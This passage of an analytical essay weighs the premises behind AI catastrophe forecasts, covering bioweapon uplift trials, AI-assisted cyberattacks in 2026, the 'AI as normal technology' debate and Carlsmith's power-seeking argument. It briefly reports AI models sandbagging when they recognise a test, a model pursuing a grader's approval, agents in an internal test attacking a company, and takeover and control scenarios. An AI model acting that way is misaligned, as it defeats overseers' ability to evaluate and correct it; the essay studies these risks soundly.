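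The tobacco industry eventually lost much of that fight in the United States, where the share of adults who smoke fell from 42 percent in 1965 to less than 12 percent by 2022. So a rich industry can delay a response for decades without defeating it. The comparison may be too hopeful for AI, because governments and employers never depended on cigarettes to do their work, and people could lose the means to respond during a delay of decades.

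Persuasion could weaken opposition before it forms. Kulveit and colleagues argue that societies need time to learn to resist new kinds of manipulation, as they did with spam, and that AI may produce new kinds faster than people can learn. AI can change minds. In a 2024 experiment by Thomas Costello and two co-authors, people who believed a conspiracy theory discussed it with a chatbot, and their belief fell by about 20 percent on average, an effect that lasted at least two months. That chatbot argued for the truth, but its owner could have given it another aim.

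So far, though, using AI has not made people fond of it. Young adults have led in adopting it, yet 65 percent of Americans under 30 said in an ABC News poll that it was bad for society, compared with 53 percent of those aged 40 and over. Companies may not have tried very hard to improve people's opinion of AI through their chatbots, so the poll doesn't show that such an effort would fail.

Surveillance has the best evidence behind it. Martin Beraja and co-authors found that local governments in China bought more facial-recognition technology after unrest, and that the purchases reduced later protests. But surveillance didn't prevent protests against strict Covid rules in several Chinese cities in November 2022, and the government dropped most of the rules within weeks. The protests were probably not the only reason, because the rules were also hurting the economy and failing to contain the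 virus. The police later traced many of the protesters through their phones.

These pressures should all grow as AI takes over more work. This is the equation's case of fading resistance. Opponents of AI therefore have the most influence while companies still need staff and governments still need taxpayers and soldiers. But at that stage, many people will find AI useful and will not yet have lost much because of it.

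## The premise that knowledge is all that attackers lack

Misuse scenarios, which depend little on how the public reacts, rest on four claims about attackers and the people who guard against them:

1. Enough people want to cause mass harm.
2. Missing knowledge is the main thing that stops them.
3. AI supplies that knowledge.
4. Defenders don't adapt in time.

Writers seldom defend the claim that attackers lack only knowledge. Swoboda et al. and Chin, for example, assume that the new attackers already have the skill, equipment and organisation they need.

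### Skill and organisation in weapons programmes

Ben Ouagrham-Gormley (2015), in *Barriers to Bioweapons*, studied past biological weapons programmes and found that they were slow and expensive and rarely achieved what was expected, whatever their budget. She attributes this largely to tacit knowledge, meaning skill that people can't fully put into words and usually learn by working beside someone who has it. Adalja (2015), in *What are the Barriers to Bioweapons?*, credits the scholar Kathleen Vogel with identifying the same need for tacit knowledge. Vogel examined how scientists built poliovirus from synthetic DNA in 2002 and found that the work depended on craft skills that their published method didn't fully convey.

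Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy* applies the argument to AI with a Soviet example. A Russian institute designed an anthrax weapon and sent samples and detailed instructions to a factory in Kazakhstan. The factory took five years to produce the weapon. Its staff filled the gaps in their knowledge only when a team from the institute came to work beside them, and they needed three more years of testing to adapt the method to their site. If professionals with state funding struggled this much with written instructions, an amateur with instructions from a chatbot should struggle more.

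She also argues that some of this knowledge belongs to teams and disappears when they break up. Secrecy makes learning harder, because members of a covert group can't freely consult outsiders or one another. Growing a dangerous organism is only an early stage of making a weapon, so an AI that helps with that stage may not make the later ones any easier.

The Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo wanted to kill on a large scale and had thousands of members, trained scientists and plenty of money. It tried for years to make biological weapons, but investigators know of no deaths from them. The anthrax it released in Tokyo in 1993 was a harmless strain used in vaccines. The cult had more success with chemical weapons, and its nerve gas attack on the Tokyo subway in 1995 killed 14 people and injured thousands. By then it had destroyed some of its chemical stock because it feared a police raid.

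Aum's record supports Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument about organisation, but it is weaker evidence that knowledge doesn't matter, because better information can prevent mistakes like releasing a harmless strain.

Other researchers think the argument from tacit knowledge is dangerously reassuring. Brent and McKelvey (2025), in *Contemporary Foundation AI Models Increase Biological Weapons Risk*, point to the Norwegian extremist Anders Breivik, who did complex chemical work alone to build the bomb that killed eight people in Oslo in 2011. They also found that three AI models from 2024 gave accurate guidance on recovering a live virus. Their case would be stronger if someone without training had followed that guidance in a laboratory.

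In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Bostock and Mak (2026) divide tacit knowledge by how long it takes to acquire. Novices can learn basic manual techniques in days or weeks, but learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biology and biomedicine in 2022, so basic laboratory skill is not rare. Jia and colleagues think the simplest kinds of misuse need only these basic skills.

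How much attackers need besides knowledge therefore depends on the attack. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's main examples are weapons that a state wanted to produce in quantity. People who fear an engineered pandemic are thinking of a disease that would spread by itself, and such an attack may require less organisation than the Soviet anthrax programme did.

### Trials with novices

Until recently, few researchers had tested whether AI helps untrained people with such work. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (2026) compares the earlier trials. OpenAI tested 100 experts and students in 2024 and found at most a mild benefit. Two trials in real laboratories had eight and ten participants, too few to settle the question.

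Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, ran a much larger study. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly gave 77 of them access to the internet and leading AI models. The other 76 had only the internet. For eight weeks, the participants worked alone on harmless tasks that resembled parts of the process of making a virus. The models ran without the filters that companies use to block dangerous requests, and the staff who judged the results didn't know who had used AI.

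The main measure was whether participants completed all three core tasks:

| Success on all three core tasks | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---:|---:|
| The researchers' assumption when planning the trial | 40.4% | 18.8% |
| Forecast by specialists and superforecasters | 27.0% | 12.0% |
| Actual result | 5.2% | 6.6% |

Four people succeeded with AI and five without it. Participants in both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Over the eight weeks, those with AI came to think it was helping them less, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped.

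But AI may still have helped. When growing cells, 69 percent of people with AI succeeded, compared with 55 percent of those without it, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. People with AI also tended to get further before they failed. Hong and colleagues estimate that AI raised success on a typical task about 1.4-fold, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. So few people completed the core tasks that the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success.

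A co-author, writing for METR (2026), reports that the result surprised most experts and led several people to lower their risk estimates somewhat. The co-author warns that the trial covered only one threat, a novice doing laboratory work. It would be harder to test whether AI helps a team of experts design something new.

Novices did far better with AI when they worked only on computers. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave 57 novices difficult biology problems, with up to 13 hours for the longest. Ten had no scientific background and alternated between working with and without AI. The other 47, who could program, mostly did one task each, either with or without AI. Novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those without it. They also beat experts, who had only the internet, on three of the four tests that allowed a comparison.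 The AI models alone often did better than novices using them.

These two trials seem to confirm what Ben Ouagrham-Gormley and Vogel argued, since AI helped people answer questions much more than it helped them do things. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) complicated that reading in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* by going back through the participants' notebooks and conversations with AI. In one task they examined, people had to plan on a computer before working by hand. The original coding suggested that 56 people with AI had planned correctly and that only 12 of them (21 percent) had then succeeded, which made hands-on skill look like the main obstacle.

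Rodriguez and colleagues found that only 29 had used a plan that could have worked. Of those, 12 succeeded, or 41 percent. Those 29 may have been more careful than the rest, so this rate could overstate how well an average novice would do with a correct plan. Still, many of the failures began with bad advice. Rodriguez and colleagues report that 2026 models no longer make several of the consequential mistakes they found and handle badly written questions better.

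The trials therefore weaken the older argument's claim about individual manual skill. More than half of the novices without AI grew cells, which the researchers had expected to be difficult because people usually learn it from a mentor. The claim about organisation still stands, largely because nobody tested it. Hong and colleagues provided an equipped laboratory and all the materials, and their participants never had to combine the separate tasks into a whole project.

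Newer evidence is limited. Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (November 2026) describes a small trial in which novices wrote plans with either the company's own model or a Chinese one, Kimi K3. The trial involved no laboratory work, and its results weren't statistically significant. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (2026) also warns that a model may perform below its ability if it recognises such a trial.

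Automation could also reduce the need for hands-on skill. *Biosecurity for labs run by AI agents* (Turner, 2026) discusses a laboratory at Shanghai Jiao Tong University where AI agents turn a request in ordinary language into an experiment and run the equipment. People built the laboratory, prepared its supplies and fixed some breakdowns. The demonstrations involved only DNA and related molecules, so they don't show that a novice could use such a laboratory for dangerous work. But its users can rely on the tacit knowledge of the people who built it instead of acquiring that knowledge themselves, an option Soviet factories didn't have.

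### How many people want mass death

Terrorists have rarely used biological weapons. According to figures from the research organisation RAND, cited by AI CERTs, only 36 of 209,706 terrorist incidents over fifty years were biological attacks, or about one in 5,800. Most of those 36 were presumably not attempts to kill on a huge scale.

The terrorism researcher Brian Jenkins argued in the 1970s that terrorists wanted a lot of people watching more than a lot of people dead. Most have a political aim, and a plague would kill their supporters along with their enemies. Jenkins later accepted that some groups did want many deaths, especially after the attacks of 11 September 2001.

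Attackers who kill many people have also tended to need an organisation. Victor Asal and Karl Rethemeyer studied 395 terrorist organisations active between 1998 and 2005 and found that large, well-connected groups and those that held territory were deadlier. Such groups are easier for the police and intelligence services to notice. AI might weaken this safeguard by doing work that used to require accomplices.

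However, a record of attacks doesn't show whether people avoided a weapon because they didn't want to use it or because they couldn't. If terrorists avoided biological weapons because they were too hard to make, their interest could grow once making them became easier. Some killers also have no political aim to restrain them. In 2015 a Germanwings co-pilot deliberately crashed an airliner, killing all 150 people on board. He already had the means to kill many people, and neither his training nor his employer's checks stopped him.

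Expertise doesn't guarantee peaceful intentions either. Letters containing anthrax killed five people in the United States in 2001, and the FBI concluded that a scientist at an Army biodefence laboratory had sent them. He died before he could be tried, and a scientific panel later found that the laboratory evidence alone couldn't prove where the anthrax came from. If the FBI was right, the attacker already had the knowledge he needed without AI.

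Recent cases are hard to interpret. Engadget's *Anthropic caught scientists using Claude to further biological weapon research* covers five cases in which Anthropic suspected misuse of its models. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, explained that users don't announce a plan to kill everybody, and research on a vaccine can look much like research on a weapon. In The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*, Andrew Weber, who reviewed the findings before their release, describes them as examples of state-sponsored work. If he is right, the users probably already had expertise and an organisation, unlike the lone attacker in most misuse scenarios, and the help AI gives experts is more worrying.

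Even if very few people want mass death, one of them may be enough. Suppose that n people are capable of an attack and that each has a chance p of attempting one in a given year, independently of the others. The chance that a particular person makes no attempt is 1 − p. The chance that nobody does is (1 − p)^n, so the chance of at least one attempt is 1 − (1 − p)^n. The table uses invented values of p:

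| Capable people | p is one in a million | p is one in 100 million |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.001% |
| 100,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 10 million | more than 99.9% | 9.5% |

If n people are able to attack and each independently does so with probability p, the chance of at least one attack is roughly n times p, as long as that chance is small. Giving a hundred times as many people the ability to attack then raises the chance about as much as making each of the original people a hundred times as likely to attack. Bostrom's vulnerable world hypothesis relies on this arithmetic.

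A past without attempts gives only limited reassurance. Suppose that 30,000 people have been capable of such an attack for 20 years, or 600,000 person-years, and none has tried. The annual chance that a capable person tries, p, could still be one in 200,000, because at that rate there would be about a 5 percent chance of seeing no attempts. If AI raised the number of capable people to a million and p stayed the same, the chance of at least one attempt would be above 99 percent each year.

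Yet most attempts may fail. If each one has a chance s of causing a catastrophe, the formula becomes 1 − (1 − ps)^n. With 100,000 capable people, p at one in a million and s at 1 percent, the yearly chance of a catastrophe falls from 9.5 percent to 0.1 percent, but that still adds up to about 5 percent over 50 years. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley's argument is mostly about s. If she is right that organisation is a separate barrier, s could be tiny even when n is large.

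The formula also treats everyone as equally dangerous. Trained biologists have careers to lose and colleagues who might notice strange behaviour. People who gained the ability from AI might have neither, which would raise the average p. But many might lack the patience for months of failed experiments. Attempts also aren't independent, because a widely publicised attack can inspire others.

### Cyberattacks as a test of defenders

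Criminals and governments carry out cyberattacks every day, so the motive clearly exists. This makes cybersecurity in 2026 a better test than anything in biology of the claim that defenders don't adapt.

AI clearly gave attackers more help. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes operations the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026, and concludes that sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers. One group of Russian spies used AI to check whether security products had detected its malware, then rebuilt the malware until they no longer did. In another case, criminals stole login credentials for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with AI agents doing almost all the work.

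The rise continued in the autumn. Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*, reports that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) had seen more AI-assisted attacks since September. Many attackers combined freely available hacking tools with cheap open models or illegally resold access to other models. Japan's privacy regulator received 830 reports of breaches by unauthorised access in the first 16 days of October, according to Nippon.com's *Double Trouble* (2026). That is about eight times the daily rate in the spring, when it received fewer than 200 reports a month. Many of the breaches probably involved AI, but the count doesn't show how many.

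None of the weaknesses the attackers used were new, and *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* (CyberScoop, 2026) reported that the NCSC thought good security practice would prevent nearly all the attacks it had seen. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) blamed "tech on the cheap" for leaving British organisations exposed. In other words, many defenders had the knowledge they needed but hadn't spent the money to use it.

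More attacks can do more harm even if none is more sophisticated than before. Suppose that a company stops 99 percent of attempts, each independent of the others. The chance that at least one attempt succeeds is about 10 percent for ten attempts and 63 percent for 100. The company would have to stop 99.9 percent of attempts to bring the chance for 100 back down to about 10 percent. Attackers can make more attempts by running more software, whereas a company may have to replace old systems and retrain its staff to stop more of them.

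The largest theft of the year shows how hard it can be to say what AI contributed. In late October, hackers stole about $6.3 billion from the cryptocurrency exchange Binance. The FBI blamed North Korea, as The Record reported in *FBI blames N. Korea’s TraderTraitor for Binance theft...* (2026). Binance's investigation described months of preparation that included sham job interviews and the hijacking of an AI tool. The security executive Ori Segal disputed AI's importance in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* (2026), arguing that the tool belonged to Binance and was the only novelty, and that the other steps needed no AI.

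If Segal is right, the theft is poor evidence that AI gives attackers knowledge they lacked. North Korea's hackers had stolen huge sums before. But the theft does show that defenders can create new weaknesses by adopting AI, a problem that misuse scenarios rarely mention.

Companies can also give defenders a head start. In April, Anthropic released its new model Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organisations, because it was much better at hacking than earlier models and they could use it to secure their software. Epoch AI (2026), a research group, reviewed the public evidence in *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* and found a real jump in the ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend. The practical gain in finding flaws was less clear. In June, Anthropic released a model of the same class to the public with safeguards that sent some requests to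 a weaker model.

Restricting the strongest model probably did little to stop the ordinary attacks of the autumn. Apart from one attempt to copy a model's abilities, the misuse Anthropic described involved its weaker models. The head start was more useful against attacks that only the strongest models could carry out, but it will shrink as cheaper models catch up. By early December, Britain's NCSC was warning of such attacks more urgently in *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026).

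The events of 2026 therefore only partly support the premise about defenders. Security staff knew how to stop most attacks, and some got access to a powerful model before the public did, but many organisations were slow to use what was available. None of these attacks came close to killing millions of people.

Defenders would have less time in a pandemic. A software company can send a fix to millions of computers within hours, though some owners install it late. The first Covid vaccine widely used in Western countries was first authorised about 11 months after the virus's genome was published, which was exceptionally fast, and factories then had to produce billions of doses.

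## The premises behind reassuring accounts

In misuse scenarios, slow institutions leave people exposed. Narayanan and Kapoor see an advantage in the same slowness, because hospitals, companies and governments that take decades to adopt AI have that time to notice what goes wrong.

They set out this view in April 2025 in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. By "normal" they don't mean unimportant, since they put AI in the same class as electricity and the internet. They divide the path from a new capability to its effects on society into four stages:

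1. **Invention.** Researchers find better methods, such as large language models.
2. **Innovation.** Companies turn the methods into products.
3. **Adoption.** People and firms decide to use the products and learn how.
4. **Diffusion.** Use spreads through society, as organisations, laws and habits change to accommodate it.

Each stage has limits on how fast it can move, and many of them come from outside the AI. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars needed more than two decades because each round of learning had to happen on real roads, where mistakes hurt people. Electric dynamos were common for almost 40 years before factories gained much from them, because owners first had to redesign their buildings around production lines.

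Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that benefits and harms arise when people deploy AI, which leaves many chances to intervene. They also write in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* that control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". Operators can restrict a system's access, monitor it, and make it stop automatically when it crosses a threshold, all without knowing its goals.

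Their reassurance depends on these premises:

1. Serious harm begins with deployment, not development.
2. Better AI doesn't greatly speed up the later stages.
3. Small, visible harms come before large ones.
4. Companies that neglect safety lose customers or their licence.
5. Ordinary safeguards can hold a capable system even if it is misaligned.

Narayanan and Kapoor explicitly leave out military AI, including the fear that governments will automate their armies. They also decline to predict what comes after the world they describe. In Cotra and Narayanan's *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?* (2025), Ajeya Cotra imagined a world where human chief executives are in charge only on paper, because every competitor lets AI decide. Narayanan answered that "we're definitely headed for that world", though over decades, and that he wasn't sure it was a safety risk. Kulveit and colleagues fear much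 the same world and also expect it to arrive gradually. Slow diffusion is therefore a much better reason to doubt rapid takeover than to doubt gradual disempowerment.

### Harm before deployment

The attack on Hugging Face is hard to reconcile with the first premise, because it came from an internal test of mostly a research model rather than a product. Narayanan and Kapoor could reply that running thousands of agents with a route to the internet is already a kind of deployment. This reply would preserve the premise but make it much less reassuring, because deployment would begin inside the laboratory, before customers or regulators had seen the system.

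Criminals also skip most of the stages that slow organisations down. Kapoor and Narayanan accepted in May 2026, in the newsletter they named after their essay *AI as Normal Technology*, that an attacker doesn't have to wait for organisations to adopt AI. As a made-up example, suppose a hospital needs 20 years to benefit from an idea: two for a better model, two for a product, six for training and ten for reorganisation. If AI makes the first stage ten times faster, the hospital still waits 18.2 years. A criminal who needs only the better model and six months to learn to use it would wait about eight months instead of two and a half years.

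An AI company that uses its own models for research has no outside buyers to persuade, so its position is closer to the criminal's than to the hospital's. In *AI 2027*, the danger develops inside such a company.

Narayanan told Cotra that agents do best where mistakes have minor consequences. Customers will abandon an agent that books the wrong flight one time in 20, but a hacker can use one that fails 19 times out of 20. Agents' unreliability may therefore do little to delay harmful uses, even though it delays useful ones.

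On the fourth premise, Narayanan and Kapoor point to self-driving cars. Waymo, which has a reputation for caution, leads the industry, while the more aggressive Cruise fell behind, partly because it lost its licence. But crashes happen in public, and a regulator can link them to one company. In their May essay, they also complain that decades of added procedure and veto points have hampered the American government. They rely on the state to punish careless companies while doubting that it can organise society's defences, much as some catastrophe scenarios assume both a weak state and a strong one.

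### How fast AI improves and spreads

AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected. METR measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that the model completes with a 50% success rate. In November 2026, METR reported that the horizon on its mostly software tasks was doubling about every 3.6 months. The horizon was about an hour in March 2025, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on newer, harder tasks.

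Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). Superforecasters, people with a proven record of accurate prediction, and the general public were the least accurate. AI experts did better but still underestimated AI, while company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Todd, who expected faster progress than most, had predicted that AI would score 32 percent on the FrontierMath benchmark by the end of 2026. Models reached 94 percent by September.

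Forecasts of AI's social effects have a more mixed record. In 2021, Daniel Kokotajlo, lead author of *AI 2027*, wrote a scenario covering the years up to 2026. Narayanan and Kapoor call its technical predictions "eerily accurate" but say its predictions about social effects mostly pointed in the wrong direction, a point Kokotajlo conceded.

OpenAI said in September 2026 that it had 1.2 billion weekly users, compared with ChatGPT's 100 million in 2023. Narayanan and Kapoor have a good reply to such figures, that access is not the same as diffusion. Almost a year after ChatGPT gained models that reason before answering, fewer than 1 percent of its users chose them on any given day. In August 2024, 40 percent of American adults used generative AI, but it took up only 0.5 to 3.5 percent of working hours.

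Those figures are now old, and revenue is a better sign of serious use than the number of accounts. Todd counted $100 billion in combined annualised revenue for OpenAI and Anthropic by July 2026, while superforecasters had expected $90 billion by the end of the year. AI is therefore spreading faster than skilled forecasters expected, though $100 billion is still less than 0.1 percent of world output. As of May, American unemployment was below 5 percent and economic growth was ordinary.

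An ordinary economy is weaker evidence for Narayanan and Kapoor than it seems, because their opponents expect one too. In November 2025 the two men and some of the *AI 2027* team published a joint statement in Asterisk, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*. Both sides agreed that AI would behave like a normal technology until somebody built "strong AGI", which can do virtually everything the best humans can, but faster and cheaper. We can't use today's unemployment rate to judge which side is right about what would happen after that.

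### What would count against the thesis

Narayanan and Kapoor say that a breakthrough announced tomorrow shouldn't make anyone more sceptical of their view, just as disappointment with GPT-5 in 2025 shouldn't have persuaded anyone of it. This is consistent, since their thesis is about what happens after a capability exists. But they also call the thesis "almost tautological", so they could be accused of making an unfalsifiable claim, as Barnett and colleagues accused Yudkowsky and Soares of doing.

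They mostly escape the charge, because they have said what would change their minds:

| Evidence they would take seriously | Where it stood in late 2026 |
|---|---|
| A general personal assistant that works well enough for people to want it, by 2025 or 2026 | Two large companies sell or offer one, but its reliability is unclear |
| AI that learns a messy real-world task almost entirely in a laboratory | Agents in a test broke into a real company, but hacking tolerates many failures |
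| Attackers gaining more than defenders as AI gets better at hacking | Attacks rose sharply, though known precautions would have stopped nearly all of them |
| AI that improves itself | AI is speeding up AI research, but people still take part |
| Strong AGI, built and deployed within a decade | Not yet |

The personal assistant is the most specific of these tests. Narayanan told Cotra in April 2025 that an assistant able to send emails and book flights would be "a big shift" if it worked out of the box. Seventeen months later, OpenAI launched agents called Dots, which can browse, send email and buy things. OpenAI opened them to subscribers paying $20 a month on 2 December, according to Fortune's *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (2026). Meta's chief executive said in October that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada, about 3 percent of the population, had set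 up accounts with its rival agent, Muse, in a month and a half, according to CNA's *Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy* (2026). Narayanan's test depends on how often the agents make expensive mistakes, which neither announcement shows.

Self-improvement matters more for the overall thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor wrote in September 2025 that the field was nowhere close to it. They expected limits outside the AI to keep self-improvement from leading to superintelligence, but acknowledged in a footnote that they were more likely to be wrong if it happened. *The Crazy AI People Are Directionally Correct* (Williams 2026) cites a recent METR assessment of Anthropic, which found that the company's models had improved on benchmarks at nearly twice their earlier rate since October 2025, and that AI probably caused most of the current acceleration. This falls well short of an intelligence explosion,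 but Narayanan and Kapoor's claim that the field is nowhere close to self-improvement no longer looks right.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a few predictions that a better model could directly disprove. They expect that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people, especially teams using simple software, at forecasting events such as elections or at persuading people to act against their own interests.

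They have kept their main position through 2026. In May they examined Google's claim that a team of agents had built an operating system for $916 from a single prompt. The prompt was thousands of lines long, and Google hadn't released the code. They nevertheless accepted the mounting evidence that agents can work for very long periods without getting stuck. In October Narayanan defended the thesis again in the Ezra Klein Show episode *Intelligence Isn't Power* (2026), whose title summarises his answer to the view that a sufficiently clever machine must end up in charge.

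### Whether talk of extinction distracts

Other critics focus less on the probability of extinction than on the effects of talking about it. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs' Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, calls this talk a convenient way for executives to avoid discussing harms that AI already causes. Sinha (2026), in *Artificial or 'Super Intelligent'?*, writes that safety fears "completely hijacked" public debate in September, and that this seems to happen at least once a year.

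The premise is that attention is limited, so worrying about extinction makes people worry less about everything else. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three survey experiments, 10,800 people in the United States and Britain read headlines about AI's catastrophic risks, present harms or benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe but not less worried about present harms. Overall, people remained more concerned about present harms than about catastrophe.

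This is good evidence about readers, but it doesn't cover everything the critics allege. The experiments didn't study newspapers or legislatures, which have limited space and time for any subject. Lennard's complaint is also mainly about executives, who might find the subject convenient even if the public isn't distracted.

The events of September fit the experiments better than the complaint that talk of extinction distracts people from present harms. Lennard herself notes that opposition to data centres and AI in classrooms was growing when the executives gave their warnings. The AI bans in New York City and Los Angeles schools came that same month, so fear of extinction did not stop officials from acting on a harm they could already see. Even if talk of extinction did distract people, that would be a reason to talk about it less, but it would not show that extinction is unlikely.

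### Newport, Ball and Pinker

In *Superintelligence is a Fairy Tale. But Chasing It Can Still Cause Harm* (2026), the computer scientist Cal Newport relies on the technological premise, stated flatly, that Anthropic and OpenAI can't build superintelligent AI. He says it would need many further inventions and that nobody knows whether it is possible at all. He dismisses the idea that AI could make those inventions itself as a trope that futurists have repeated since the 1960s. However, an old idea can still come true, and METR's finding about Anthropic suggests that part of this one has. Newport has better grounds for saying that nobody has shown how to get from today's models to a machine beyond human control, but his argument needs the stronger claim that companies won't find out how.

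The science writer Philip Ball objects in *We're all going to die, but not from AI* (2026) that the industry has set the terms of debate for years, and that journalists assume the people who build AI must know best. He is right to question their expertise. Someone who trains models has no special knowledge of how voters, courts or armies would respond, and the scenarios depend heavily on those responses.

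But Ball also assumes that the industry imposed the story, and his own examples don't fit that assumption well. He mentions Bostrom and Stephen Hawking, neither of whom ran an AI company, and Geoffrey Hinton, who left Google to speak more freely. The origin of a warning also doesn't show whether it is true. *The men building AI want us to fear it* (Samrat X and Sharma, 2026) accepts that executives may have selfish reasons for their warnings but says that dismissing the danger could be catastrophic.

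The psychologist Steven Pinker has argued against AI catastrophe scenarios since his 2018 book *Enlightenment Now*, where he wrote that people confuse intelligence with a desire to dominate. He argued that humans have both because they evolved in competition with one another, but that a designed machine could be intelligent without wanting to dominate. He also expected engineers to test their systems and add safeguards as they developed them. In *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, Pinker (2026) quotes the race ending of *AI 2027*.

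Pinker and Bostrom agree that intelligence doesn't determine a system's goals, but Bostrom reaches the opposite conclusion because of his instrumental convergence thesis. Pinker's conclusion requires that AI systems have only the aims their designers give them, or at least that any unintended aims stay harmless. Højmark and colleagues' experiment counts against the first premise, because nobody had set the grader's approval as the model's goal. Whether unintended aims stay harmless remains open, since a model that wants high marks need not want to rule.

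### A position in between

Narayanan and Kapoor say that it is hard to find a middle ground between their view and *AI 2027*. Each rests on its own theory of how technology changes society, so someone who combines premises from both may contradict themselves. For instance, it would be odd to believe both that a laboratory can build a machine able to do any job and that the machine would first need decades of practice in each industry. They add that if their view is wrong, it is probably wrong as a whole.

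The AI Futures Project also treats the disagreement as broad. Its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six theses from *AI as Normal Technology*, including the claims that advanced AI will spread slowly, that control without alignment is enough, and that people can set "speculative" risks aside.

Narayanan and Kapoor say that their arguments about the economy and about safety hardly overlap, so a reader can consistently accept one set and reject the other. The journalist Derek Thompson takes this middle position. He agrees that AI will change the labour market slowly but thinks that its dangers could emerge quickly.

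Their joint statement with the authors of *AI 2027* narrows the gap further:

| What both sides accept | What they still dispute |
|---|---|
| Strong AGI in the next decade would not be a normal technology | Whether a laboratory could build it without long practice in the real world |
| AI could match or beat experts on most current benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | How much those scores reveal about real work |
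| AI might still fail at booking a flight at the end of 2029 | Whether such flaws would last 5 to 10 years or much longer |
| Nobody has solved alignment, so it must not be the only defence | Whether other controls would hold a superhuman system |
| A secret burst of self-improvement would be dangerous | Whether a shortage of real-world data would prevent one |

They also agree on several policies, including audits and more technical expertise in government.

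The first row matters most. Narayanan and Kapoor accept that if people build and deploy strong AGI within the decade, their view "has failed and/or is no longer useful". Kokotajlo and his co-authors accept that strong AGI might not arrive that soon, and at the time their median dates ranged from 2030 to 2035. A person can therefore give each theory some probability without contradiction, and doing so doesn't amount to holding a third theory.

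Williams, who also takes a middle position, thinks that people who expect imminent superintelligence are right about AI's direction but probably wrong about its speed and scale. He starts from the principle that extraordinary events are rare, but applying it to AI requires a premise about what to compare AI with. Someone who compares AI with past technologies will expect gradual change, while someone who compares it with the arrival of humans may not. Williams admits that he knows of no decisive sceptical argument, and he thinks society should take this into account in its decisions.

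A premise can also be wrong when both sides accept it. The joint statement says that in early 2029 AI systems still "will not be able to independently discover new science". Ten months after the statement, OpenAI's agents produced a computer-checked solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. Optimists and pessimists had both expected too little of AI on this point, although people chose the problem and the signatories might not count mathematics as science.

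## Which premises move the conclusion most

A mistaken premise does little damage to a forecast if the conclusion barely depends on it. When a scenario is a single chain of premises, its probability is a product:

R = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Here p₁ is the chance that the first premise is true, and each later p is the chance that a premise is true if all the earlier ones are. Doubling any of these numbers doubles R, so how much a premise can change R depends on how much informed people disagree about it. We can measure this by dividing the highest defensible estimate by the lowest. If estimates of a premise run from 80 to 100 percent, the choice among them can change R by a factor of at most 1.25. If they run from 10 to 80 percent, it can change R by a factor of 8.

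### Carlsmith's six premises

Joseph Carlsmith, then at the grant-making organisation Open Philanthropy, put the case for takeover into this form in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2021). He estimates the chance that AI systems cause an existential catastrophe by 2070. He means systems that beat the best humans at tasks such as research, strategy or persuasion, make and carry out plans, and understand what they could do with power over people.

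In 2023 the forecasting company Good Judgment asked superforecasters to judge the same six premises. The last column below shows what happens to Carlsmith's total if their figure replaces his for that premise alone:

| Premise, assuming those above it | Carlsmith | Superforecasters | New total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Building such systems becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 80% | 6.3% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 90% | 5.8% |
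| Systems that would seek power in unintended ways are much easier to build than safe ones, and still look attractive to use | 40% | 58% | 7.4% |
| Some of them seek power and cause over $1 trillion in damage | 65% | 25% | 2.0% |
| People fail to correct this, and AI permanently disempowers humanity | 40% | 5% | 0.6% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 40% | 2.2% |

Carlsmith's own figures multiply to about 5 percent. The fifth premise, that human correction fails, affects this total most. Varying it from 10 to 80 percent moves the total from 1.3 to 10.3 percent, while varying the last premise from 80 to 100 percent moves it only from 4.3 to 5.4 percent. However, the range for the last premise leaves out some informed estimates, such as the superforecasters' 40 percent. The superforecasters may have doubted, as Matthew Barnett does, that a loss of power is always a disaster.

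The superforecasters gave the first three premises higher probabilities than Carlsmith did, and gave the rest much lower ones. Combining their figures for the first three with his for the rest gives an overall probability of about 10 percent, while the reverse combination gives about 0.1 percent. They disagreed mainly about what people would do once dangerous systems were in use.

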